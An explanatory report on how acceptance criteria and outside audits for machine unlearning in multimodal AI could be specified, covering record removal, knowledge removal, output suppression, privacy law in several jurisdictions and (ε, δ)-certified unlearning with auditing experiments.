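# Acceptance criteria for machine unlearning in multimodal AI systems, and how outsiders could audit them

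## What is machine unlearning, and what would an acceptance criterion specify?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove the influence of chosen training data, or knowledge of a chosen subject, without retraining the whole model. Engineers and policymakers took it up around 2016 to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Interest has since spread to copyright disputes and hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

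Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) surveyed methods for verifying unlearning in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* and found no standard framework. A model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another. An acceptance criterion would fill that gap by specifying a measurement, a threshold and a permitted error rate, which together decide whether a claim of forgetting passes.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

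An engineer can delete a record from a database because each record is stored in its own place. A model instead consists of weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts slightly after every batch of examples to reduce the model's errors. One photograph leaves small changes scattered across many weights. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, give two reasons why nobody can simply subtract those changes afterwards. Training is random, so the same data yields a different model on each run. It is also incremental, so the update from one record alters what every later record contributes. When a facial recognition company deletes a user's stored pictures, their influence on the model therefore remains.

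In the standard vocabulary, the forget set is the part of the training data whose influence has to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained in the same way on the retain set alone. Researchers often call this retraining the "gold standard", because data left out of training cannot have shaped the weights.

Because training is random, the reference is really a spread of possible models, and the formal definitions compare one spread with another. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set them out. Unlearning is exact when the procedure produces models with the same probability distribution as retraining on the retain set. It is approximate when

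Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some chosen measure of distance and τ is a tolerance. The distance can run between weights or between behaviours, and the best-known version, (ε, δ)-unlearning, limits how reliably anyone could tell the two kinds of model apart.

Exact unlearning does not always require retraining the whole model. One scheme, SISA, splits the training data into separate shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. After a deletion request, the provider retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the record. But Bogen and colleagues point out that providers cannot retrofit SISA to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Approximate methods edit existing weights. Gradient ascent, for instance, runs the training rule in reverse on the forget set to make the model worse at predicting it. This is usually combined with ordinary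 training on the retain set to limit the damage.

The claims that most need checking concern large models edited by approximate methods. These models seldom have a retrained reference, because building one costs about as much as the original training. Every substitute weakens the comparison somewhat, but Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes if the claimant states them openly. Examples include a version of the model saved before the forget set was added, or a smaller retraining study.

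### Three requests under one name

Suppose a woman learns that a company trained its model on photographs of her, and she asks the company to make the model forget. She could mean at least three things.

She may want her photographs removed from the training data, which is record removal. The first difficulty is deciding which pictures to include. Bogen and colleagues ask whether such a request covers only pictures of the person alone, or also family photographs with other people in them, or street scenes where she is in the background. Once someone has fixed the forget set, the test compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference. If news pictures of her remain in the retain set, the reference may still recognise her, and an unlearned model that recognises her equally well passes. A model that refuses every question about her would be further from the reference and so do worse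 on this test.

Or she may want the model to stop connecting her face with her name, her job or her town. No list of records defines this knowledge removal, so somebody has to decide what it covers. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. For the photographed woman, a test would prompt the model in many ways (with a portrait, a snapshot, her name, a description, a question in another language) and check that it can still answer questions about her colleagues and her town. It would be sensible to compare its responses about her with its responses about a stranger who never appeared in the data.

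She may instead be concerned about exposure, and want the service never to name her from a picture or produce her likeness. This is output suppression, and it should be tested on the public service, under both ordinary use and deliberate attempts to bypass the block. The company may succeed without changing the model's weights. It may even have to keep some means of recognising her face so that a filter can block it. Output suppression does not address a complaint that she never consented to the training.

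Meeting one of these requests does not ensure that the others are met. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse in its training data. Bogen and colleagues show that it still produces a recognisable Mickey, because the data included people's own photographs, from Disney World for example. The opposite failure, in which the output stops but the underlying knowledge remains, is at least as common in text models. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which suppressed knowledge reappeared after a rephrased question, a little further training, or quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision.

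Researchers disagree about whether "machine unlearning" should cover all of these goals. Yoon and colleagues would keep the term for record removal and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use the term broadly and divide methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or only to restrict outputs. They expect that data protection law may require removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only restriction. There is a fair case for the broad usage, and Yoon and colleagues accept part of it. They agree that reliably withholding information is often sufficient when the main danger is that users will extract it. The broad usage becomes a problem when a provider says information is "forgotten", offers as evidence only that the model does not output it, and leaves readers to assume it was removed.

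### The systems, and where the model ends

Multimodal models handle more than one kind of material, and two families matter for these claims. One is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. One component turns the picture into numbers, another does the same for the words, and further layers combine them. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open-MMUnlearning* that a single concept may be stored redundantly in the visual features, the language component and the links between them. A company could train the model to forget the woman when shown her face, and find that typing her name still brings up her employer. Cross-modal transfer is the extent to which forgetting through one kind of input holds for another.

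The other family generates images, audio or video. Many of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. The unlearning targets vary with the medium. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey by Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), lists speaker identities, memorised transcripts and licensed music as targets for audio and music systems. A program can usually score answers to questions about a photograph because they have a right answer, but a person or classifier must judge whether a generated portrait shows the person the model was meant to forget.

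In either family, the public rarely interacts with the model's weights alone. A deployed system may also include filters on inputs and outputs, a hidden system prompt with the developer's instructions, a retrieval component that fetches documents when a user asks a question, and a store of past conversations or user data. Any of these can make a conclusion about the other parts wrong. If the retrieval index still holds the woman's staff page, the system can name her even when the model can no longer do so from its weights. If an output filter blocks her name, the weights may still hold all the information about her. And if the system once inferred something about her health and saved it, editing the model will not change that entry.

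An auditor therefore needs to know which version of the system they are testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in its list of what companies might provide, distinguishes production versions, which have every safeguard in place, from low-mitigation versions, which have as few as possible. An auditor should test output suppression on the production version, but record removal and knowledge removal on the model with its safeguards off, because otherwise effective filtering could be mistaken for erasure.

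### What the criterion has to name

Most published evidence on unlearning comes from benchmarks, which compare methods but don't set a standard for acceptance. Chen and colleagues tested ten methods under one protocol, on a dataset of questions with images, with a tenth of the data as the forget set. Two methods tied for the highest overall score. GD, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, produced the most thorough forgetting, while MIP-Editor, designed for multimodal models, preserved more of the model's general ability. These results help an engineer choose a method, but they don't show whether either model had forgotten enough for anyone to accept the claim. Even the best of the ten could fail. The ranking is not very stable either. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that properly tuning the methods' settings can change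 their relative rankings.

An acceptance criterion needs six parts. The right-hand column below applies them to the photographed woman, with figures invented for the purpose.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which request, and which version of which model or system | Knowledge removal: the March version of the model, without filters, cannot identify her |
| Measurement | The inputs, the questions and the scoring | Share of correct answers to 1,000 questions about her, half with photographs and half in text only |
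| Comparison | What the result stands against | The same questions about people absent from the training data |
| Threshold | How large a difference is tolerable | At most 2 percentage points above the comparison; accuracy on the retain set within 1 point of the original model |
| Permitted error rates | How often the test may give the wrong verdict | False acceptance at most 5%, false rejection at most 10% |
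| Evidence | What the auditor receives | Unfiltered query access and the probabilities behind each answer |

The comparison determines whether a score on the forget set can be too low as well as too high. For record removal it can, because the retrained reference will often get some of the questions right, by inference or from other sources. It is therefore a mistake to treat a lower score as always better, as many evaluations do. A model that scores far below the reference has learned to avoid the topic, so a sound threshold would reject scores too far below the reference as well as those too far above it.

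Error rates are what unlearning papers most easily leave out of an acceptance criterion. The two possible errors are false acceptance, which means passing a model that has not forgotten, and false rejection, which means failing one that has. Suppose an auditor puts twenty independent questions to a model that would answer one in ten correctly. The chance that it gets none right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a score of zero is weak evidence of forgetting. Yoon and colleagues ask anyone claiming record removal to report the reference model and its origin, several measures of distance from it, and general usefulness relative to it. Their list covers the comparison well but doesn't set a pass mark or an error rate.

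All six parts must be in place before the test begins. Otherwise, Xue and colleagues warn, a provider could run several verification methods and publish only the most favorable result. A verdict also needs an end date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit finding have a validity period and be reviewed when the system changes. Unlearning needs this precaution because a little further training can bring the removed knowledge back.

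### What the auditor gets to see

Membership inference, a test that recurs throughout the subject, uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about similar new ones. An auditor could compare the model's confidence on the woman's photographs with its confidence on pictures of her taken last week. If the two look the same, the photographs have left no trace that this test can detect. The result is evidence only about record removal, because a model might show no trace of any single photograph and still recognise her face, having learned it from the others.

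How precise such a test can be depends on the auditor's access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, and so cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Grey-box access also shows the auditor some of the model's internals, such as some activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, so the auditor can also train the model further and see whether the lost knowledge returns.

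Casper and colleagues put training data, code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead counts training data as part of white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model from information about it and pair the two in a three-step scale. A certificate marked only "white-box audit" therefore leaves unclear whether the auditor had the training data. This matters because an auditor who has every weight but none of the training internals (the data, code, logs and intermediate versions) still cannot build the retrained reference.

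For record removal, it may be impossible to close the gap from the model alone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that different datasets can yield the same model, so nobody can prove from the finished weights that a given photograph played no part. It concludes that the only auditable claim a provider can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Claims of knowledge removal and output suppression are about what a model or system can do, so an outsider can at least begin to test them by asking it questions.

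## Does any law or standard say how much forgetting is enough?

A search of standards and data protection rules found no numerical threshold for machine unlearning. It also found no unlearning project at ISO or IEC, two international standards bodies that work jointly on AI. The search did not cover their 42119 series on testing AI systems, or the work of IEEE, ITU, ETSI, CEN-CENELEC, the US institute NIST or Chinese bodies, so a relevant standard may exist among those.

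Privacy law comes closer to an acceptance criterion. Rules in the EU and South Korea describe how hard it should be to recover personal data, but leave the numerical threshold to regulators and courts. A laboratory could turn some of that wording into measurements.

### Standards for AI quality

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, whose programme includes the testing of AI systems, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. The nearest published document the search found is TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which gives guidance on evaluating the quality of an AI system. It covers dozens of qualities, including correctness, robustness and confidentiality. It gives no exact measurements or thresholds because, according to its introduction, these vary with the system. ISO has marked it for revision.

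Some of the guidance's methods would suit unlearning, such as metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs. If a model can't identify the photographed woman from a portrait, it should also fail when the tester crops or mirrors the picture. The guidance also recommends test data that represent real operating conditions, and continued checks on production data after release. But it is for developers evaluating their own systems, and it gives outside auditors no criterion for accepting a result.

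A newer project, TS 25569, concerns de-identification, which means removing details that reveal whom the data describe. ISO/IEC (2026) registered it on 3 February 2026, and a working group has since prepared a draft. According to its abstract, which does not mention unlearning, the project will cover methods for use during model development.

A general standard can reasonably leave out specific thresholds, because a leak that is tolerable in a holiday-photo app may be intolerable in a model trained on medical scans. But it could still require each developer to state, before testing, a threshold and permitted error rates suited to the case.

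### The European test: an "insignificant" likelihood

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure. They can require an organisation to delete data about them on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. The article applies to personal data in general and provides no measure of erasure from a trained model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024. The opinion sets out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. For every person whose data the developer used, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by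 accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account factors such as the cost and time involved, the available technology and how the developer releases the model. A public model may therefore need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach.

A developer that trained a model unlawfully has a lot to gain from showing that it later made the model anonymous. If it can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that use, and that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of that use.

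However, anonymity requires much more than removing one person's data. Unlearning the photographed woman's data does not make a model anonymous if it can still reproduce pictures of other people. For a single erasure request, a sensible test would apply the same two likelihoods to her data alone, though the EDPB does not propose this. Some models cannot qualify as anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice.

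The opinion lists several attacks that a developer's tests could include, but it does not specify how to score them. The right-hand column below is therefore only a suggestion, again with the photographed woman as the example.

| Attack | What a tester would try | What the tester could count |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Guess which of her photographs were in the training data | Correct guesses, compared with guesses about new photographs of her |
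| Attribute inference | Work out a private fact, such as her religion, from the model's responses | Correct facts, compared with the number for strangers |
| Regurgitation and exfiltration | Get the model to output its training material, through ordinary use or an attack | Near-copies of her pictures, or of text about her |
| Model inversion and reconstruction | Rebuild her face or her records from the model's responses or weights | Rebuilt faces that a face-matching program links to her |

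These counts do not establish what "insignificant" means. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to extract her picture and they all fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times. The opinion does not specify whether 0.3% is low enough, or whether the limit applies to a single attempt or to all the attempts a determined attacker could make.

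The likelihood must be insignificant for each person, so averages can also mislead. A model that protects 999 people but readily reproduces a photograph of the thousandth would fail. A laboratory would have to look for the people most at risk, such as those with unusual or often-repeated pictures. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the tester tried.

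As proof, regulators should ideally look for records of who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results. They should also look for measures of how likely re-identification is, and for the assumptions the developer made about attackers when designing its safeguards. If a regulator cannot confirm from this evidence that the safeguards work, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

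The opinion includes unlearning only as an optional safeguard. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that the developer can assess unlearning techniques. These reports would also help auditors. A prompt that reliably produces someone's address is a good test to run before and after unlearning, provided the auditor also tries rewordings, since a developer could easily block that one prompt.

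### South Korea's test: the cost of recovery

South Korean law requires an organisation that destroys personal data to ensure that nobody can restore or regenerate it. Under official guidelines, restoration must be impossible with current technology at a cost society considers reasonable. Lawyers at Bae, Kim & Lee discussed the rule in a February 2026 column for ZDNet Korea.

Of the legal tests considered here, this is the easiest to turn into an experiment, because cost can be measured. A laboratory could give a skilled team a fixed budget of money, computing time and working hours, and see whether it can recover the woman's name from her photograph. The team could reword questions, alter the image or train the model slightly further. If £50 of extra training brings her name back, the model fails on any sensible reading of the rule. The laboratory should also give the same training to a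 comparable model that never had the information, to check that the training restores her name rather than teaching it.

Three parts of the wording are unclear. The guidelines give no figure for "reasonable cost". "Current technology" changes, so a model could pass this year and fail next year when a cheaper attack appears. The lawyers ask whether only the original data must be beyond recovery, or also the influence that remains in a model's statistical structure.

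The column argues that both readings have problems. If the rule covers the remaining influence, there may be no practical way to comply with current technology, since removing that influence from a large model can require nearly full retraining. If deleting the original files is enough, the law doesn't address what the model learned from them. The column calls on regulators to publish criteria suited to AI, and on companies to explain what they can do when someone asks for deletion.

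### What the UK regulator found

In October 2026 the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported on its two-year programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI all made or promised changes, including clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO had also selected X.AI, but paused that work after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. The ICO is monitoring the ten developers' progress, but the commitments it announced do not include a forgetting test that a model has to pass.

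Its findings suggest that many developers would struggle to prepare for one. Many did not understand well enough whether their training datasets contained personal data, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. They also had difficulty answering requests when they could not easily identify a person's data in a large dataset. A developer has to find a person's records before it can specify the forget set for record removal. The ICO also saw limited evidence that developers' safeguards worked.

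Like the EDPB, the ICO holds that a trained model may itself contain personal data. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* describes three signs of this: singling out (distinguishing one person across records or isolating the records about them), linkability (identifying a person by combining several pieces of information) and extraction.

Linkability matters especially for multimodal models, which could connect a face in one file with a name in another and a voice in a third. A tester could show the model the woman's portrait and ask for her employer, or play a recording of her and ask for her name. To test singling out, the tester could ask the model to pick her out of a mixed set of photographs. It is again useful to measure how much better the model does with her than with strangers. The ICO wants these judgements made case by case, which leaves open how large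 a difference is allowed.

The regulator has not settled its view of unlearning either. According to *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, the regulator is monitoring the field to understand how mature the methods are. It does not accept technical complexity as an excuse for breaking the law, but it acknowledges that current training practices make compliance technically challenging, and it is raising the limits of the law with the government.

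### The Delhi judgment and AI

On 29 May 2026, in *Laksh Vir Singh Yadav v. Union of India*, the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the constitutional right to privacy. It was deciding more than thirty petitions from people whose names still brought up old court records in internet searches, many of them about acquittals or settled disputes. King, Stubb & Kasiva's *Right To Be Forgotten In India* (2026) explains that the main remedies were de-indexing, which removes a record from searches for a person's name, and masking, which replaces the name in the public copy. The court did not order anyone to erase the records, and people can still find a de-indexed record by its case number, court or date.

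The court told India's technology ministry to ensure that search engines and other intermediaries complied, and to file an affidavit, or sworn statement, about compliance. The proof is therefore testimony, with no prescribed technical test. The legal database Indian Kanoon had appealed the ruling, and the appeal was still undecided on 30 September 2026, according to Srivastava's *Right to be forgotten*. That day, the court clarified that the de-indexing directions did not apply to Facebook, which had argued that it was not a search engine and had already removed the web addresses complained of.

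The directions concerned search engines, legal databases and news articles, and did not settle whether AI models must forget the same information. Mishra (2026), in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, collected the views of Indian lawyers and policy specialists. Nikhil Narendran of the law firm Trilegal said that AI models cannot currently forget specific data completely, so safeguards should keep them from revealing it. Anshul Verma of SKV Law Offices wanted companies not only to remove the data from future training sets but also to filter outputs, keep compliance records that others can audit and, where feasible, evaluate the unlearning. The specialists expected enforcement to be the hardest part, because a regulator may not be able to tell whether a company trained on someone's data or carried out an erasure request.

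If a court did apply the de-indexing remedy to a chatbot, a laboratory could test compliance by asking about each petitioner by name, in many phrasings, and counting how often the chatbot revealed the case. It would then ask by case number to check that the record was still available. This would test only output suppression, and it would not cover photographs. The direction covers searches by name, so it does not settle whether a user may upload a petitioner's picture and ask what they were once accused of.

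India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 includes a right to erasure, but the section granting it takes effect only on 13 May 2027, so it will not soon settle how much forgetting is enough.

### Orders to delete the whole model

Regulators can avoid deciding how much forgetting is enough by ordering a company to destroy a model. The EDPB says that under the GDPR they may order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate. Regulators may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

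In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the company behind the photo storage app Ever, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs and videos. Everalbum also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

Deleting a model requires no forgetting threshold, because nothing is left to measure once every copy is gone. However, it is hard to show that no copies remain. An outsider could compare the company's current service with saved responses from the old model, and a close match would be a reason to investigate. A difference would prove little, because the company might have kept a copy elsewhere or used the old model's outputs to train a new one. A sworn statement gives the company a strong reason to tell the truth, but it does not let anyone else verify the deletion.

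### Do the weights have to change?

Many of these cases involve an underlying disagreement about whether a developer can satisfy an erasure request by controlling what the system outputs. The UK regulator, the ICO, heard both sides in a 2024 consultation that drew 28 responses. It summarised the responses in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*.

Developers and industry groups mainly argued that retraining a model to remove someone's data was impractical or technically impossible. They wanted to handle erasure in the application around the model, particularly with output filters. There is a reasonable case for this, because much of the harm to a person comes from other people seeing the information, and a company can add a filter to a running service without rebuilding the model. The Delhi remedies similarly leave the record in place and make it harder to find. The EDPB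 also includes output filters among the safeguards developers might use when deploying a model.

Civil society groups replied that developers who cannot uphold people's rights have unlawful models and must retrain them on lawful data. The groups also doubted that filters work, because users can often get around them with carefully written prompts. Privacy International, in its *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, called filters inherently unreliable because they cannot cover every use. The ICO itself concluded that filters may be insufficient because "they do not actually remove the data from the model". It said that if a trained model contains personal data, the organisation needs a way to fulfil requests concerning the model as well as the training data.

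Whether a filter is enough depends largely on who can access the weights. If a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without the filter, so output controls protect very little. If the developer keeps them private, a well-tested filter might reduce the chance of obtaining data through queries to an acceptable level. That would still meet only half of the European test, since the EDPB notes that output measures may not reduce the risk of direct extraction, and it tells regulators to consider unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. A filter therefore seems adequate for a remedy like the Delhi court's, but not enough on its own to support a claim that a model is anonymous if personal data can still be extracted from its weights. Under South Korea's rule, the answer depends on whether "restoration" covers what the model has learned.

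Requiring developers to change the weights would not ensure that the knowledge is removed either, because approximate unlearning changes them and may still only suppress the knowledge. Civil society groups told the ICO that they would not accept "untested and unproven methods", and that objection applies to weak unlearning as much as to weak filters. Respondents to the ICO's consultation discussed unlearning mainly as a theoretical possibility, and developers and the wider industry gave the ICO no clear and verifiable evidence about practical measures that would let people exercise their rights.

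## How close must an unlearned model be to one that never saw the data?

European and South Korean rules leave regulators and courts to decide how much forgetting is enough. Computer scientists have a numerical standard for record removal, called (ε, δ)-unlearning. Smaller values of ε and δ mean that an unlearned model must be harder to tell from the retrained reference, but the definition doesn't specify which values should count as a pass.

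### What ε and δ promise

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, state the definition in terms of three procedures. Training, A, turns a dataset D into a model. Unlearning, U, takes that model, the dataset and the forget set F, and returns an edited model. A reference procedure, R, sees only the retain set, D∖F. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if there is an R such that, for every forget set F and every set of models O,

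Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D∖F) ∈ O] + δ, and

Pr[R(D∖F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ O] + δ.

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, and e is about 2.718. O can be any set of models that share a feature, such as more than 90% confidence on the woman's passport photograph. The first line limits the probability that an unlearned model has that feature to e^ε times the probability that a reference model has it, plus δ. The second line swaps the two models, so it also excludes procedures whose unlearned models have the feature far less often than reference models do.

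δ makes room for rare failures. Suppose a procedure retrains properly 99 times in 100 and hands back the original model the other time. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, so δ has to be far smaller than that to be worth much.

The definition also limits an observer's guesses. Suppose someone receives a model and has to decide whether it is an unlearned one or a reference. They pick any test they like and answer "unlearned" whenever the model falls in O. Their true-positive rate (TPR) is how often they give that answer about unlearned models, and their false-positive rate (FPR) is how often they give it about references. The first inequality then becomes

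TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The second inequality, applied to the models outside O, becomes 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR).

Both limits hold, so the smaller one is the effective limit. They apply to every test, including tests by an observer who has the model's weights. The table gives both limits for δ = 0.

| ε | Highest TPR at a 1% FPR | Most correct guesses, if both kinds of model are equally likely |
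|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1 the observer does barely better than chance. At ε = 5 the certificate still allows an observer to identify 99% of unlearned models with false alarms on only 1% of references. Perhaps nobody knows how to build such a test, but because the certificate does not rule one out, it is very weak evidence of forgetting.

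Even a tiny ε does not show whether the model still works. A procedure that replaces every weight with a random number achieves ε = 0, because R can do the same and the results will match. An acceptance criterion therefore needs a separate requirement for retain accuracy.

### How the proofs work

A common recipe has two steps, which Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, set out. The developer first proves that the unlearned weights lie within some distance Δ of the retrained weights. The developer then adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every weight to hide the remaining gap. The noise needs a standard deviation of at least

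σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is nearly ten times Δ. Every weight gets its own noise, so a model with a million weights moves by roughly 10,000 times Δ in total, and the proof is useful only if Δ is tiny.

To get close to the retrained weights without retraining, many methods use a Newton step:

new weights = old weights − H⁻¹g.

Here g is the slope of the model's error on the retain set, measured at the old weights, and H, the Hessian, describes how that error surface curves. The step moves the weights to the point where the error would be lowest if the surface were exactly quadratic.

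For some simple models, such as regularised logistic regression, the error surface is bowl-shaped, or convex, with one lowest point. "The retrained model" is therefore a single target, and the curvature shows how far away it is. A neural network's error surface has many valleys, and retraining may end in a different one from the current model's. One workaround adds a constant to the curvature so that the surface looks like a bowl near the current weights.

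Guo and Cao found a further weakness in existing proofs, which assume that deletion requests are a random sample of the data. Real requests cluster, for example when many people in one country exercise a new right. The retain set then has a different makeup from the original data, so the Newton step lands further from the retrained weights and the proof requires more noise. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, an existing method lost more accuracy relative to retraining as the requests became more lopsided. Their alternative takes several smaller steps, each confined to a region where the bowl approximation is reliable.

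A developer can also train the original model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. Such a model satisfies the unlearning definition for one record before anyone asks for a deletion. But the guarantee weakens as the number of records to be deleted grows. With ε = 1 per photograph and δ = 0, the guarantee for forty photographs of the same woman is only ε = 40, so a certificate has to state how many records its ε covers.

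### How far the proofs reach into deep networks

Much recent theory is limited to convex models. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) assumes convexity and leaves open whether its assumptions hold for transformers, the design behind most language models. The worked example in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) is regression with linear models. Some proofs cover non-convex models, but Ren and colleagues warn that such proofs often need smooth error surfaces or well-behaved curvature, which modern networks may lack.

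Noisy fine-tuning avoids such assumptions and works with any model and any measure of error. It first shrinks the weights to fit within a fixed radius. It then trains on the retain set, capping the size of each update, pulling the weights slightly towards zero and adding Gaussian noise. If two models go through this process, one trained with the woman's photographs and one without, the cap limits how far each update can push them apart, the pull towards zero draws them together, and the noise hides what remains of the difference.

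Dolgova and Stich applied the method to a small image model trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% (random guessing would score 10%). Another 300 steps of ordinary training did not restore it. They also proved that this type of certificate needs a minimum amount of noise at every step, however many steps the developer takes. This minimum applies to one proof technique, so a different analysis might allow less noise.

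They argue that an unlearning method that relies on the standard proof can't both produce a good model and be much faster than retraining. That proof guarantees nearly the same outcome from any starting point, including a model with random weights. If the method could turn the original model into a good unlearned model much faster than retraining, it could also turn random weights into a good model just as fast, which would itself be a faster way to retrain.

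Dolgova and Stich instead narrow the guarantee by assuming that the original and retrained models start within a certain distance of each other with high probability. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time. Together, these changes greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But the guarantee depends on the distance, which they estimated rather than proved. An auditor would have to check the estimate, and the direct way to do that is to train models without the forget set, which unlearning is supposed to avoid.

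Other methods relax different requirements. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) goes back to an earlier saved version of the model, continues training on the retain set and adds noise at the end. It covers non-convex models, but its formal analysis assumes that every training step uses the whole dataset, whereas large models train on small batches. *A Certified Unlearning Approach Without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lets providers who no longer hold the original data substitute a similar dataset. Its guarantee assumes that the provider knows exactly how different the two datasets are, but in practice providers can only estimate this.

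Certified unlearning is no longer limited to simple models, but a certificate for a large multimodal system is still a long way off. Dolgova and Stich themselves say its practical scalability is limited for very large models or strict values of ε.

### How an auditor tests a claimed ε

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, while an experiment can give a lower limit, because a successful attack rules out small values. With δ = 0, rearranging the first limit on the observer gives ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR). A test that identifies 30% of unlearned models at a 1% false-positive rate shows that ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, which refutes a claim of ε = 1. A real audit must also allow for chance, since it estimates both rates from a limited number of runs.

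Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built an auditor on this principle in July 2026. It works as follows:

1. The auditor divides a pool of candidate data into batches, picks half of them at random and trains a model on those batches plus the retain set.
2. The unlearning procedure removes the chosen batches.
3. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches were in the training data, abstaining where the evidence is weak.
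4. After repeating this many times, the auditor converts the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence.

If unlearning were perfect, the auditor could only guess at random whether an example had been in the forget set or the model had never seen it. To guess well, the auditor first runs the whole process many more times and records how confident the model is about each example in both cases. The auditor then halves the figure that the guesses imply, because two unlearned models that are each within ε of the reference can differ from each other by 2ε.

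Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and a small text model on Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the lower bounds for forget sets of randomly chosen images and for forget sets of whole roles from the plays.

| Method | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-style update, outside the conditions of its proof | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
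| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Noisy fine-tuning, certified | about 0 | not tested |

The Newton-style method has a proof for convex models, but on this network it left more trace than any other method in the study. An auditor who receives a certificate should therefore check that its assumptions hold for the model before looking at its ε.

The image results also show that accuracy can be misleading. After gradient ascent or further training, the classifier was right on about 59% of the forget set and about 54% of unseen images, which suggests near-complete forgetting, but the lower bounds were around 80.

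Values this large describe the whole forget set. The auditor made guesses on 3,000 images at once. Under the theorem, a bound of 142.5 corresponds to being right on roughly 71% of them, compared with 50% by chance. That is a serious leak, but it does not mean the auditor could identify any given image with near certainty.

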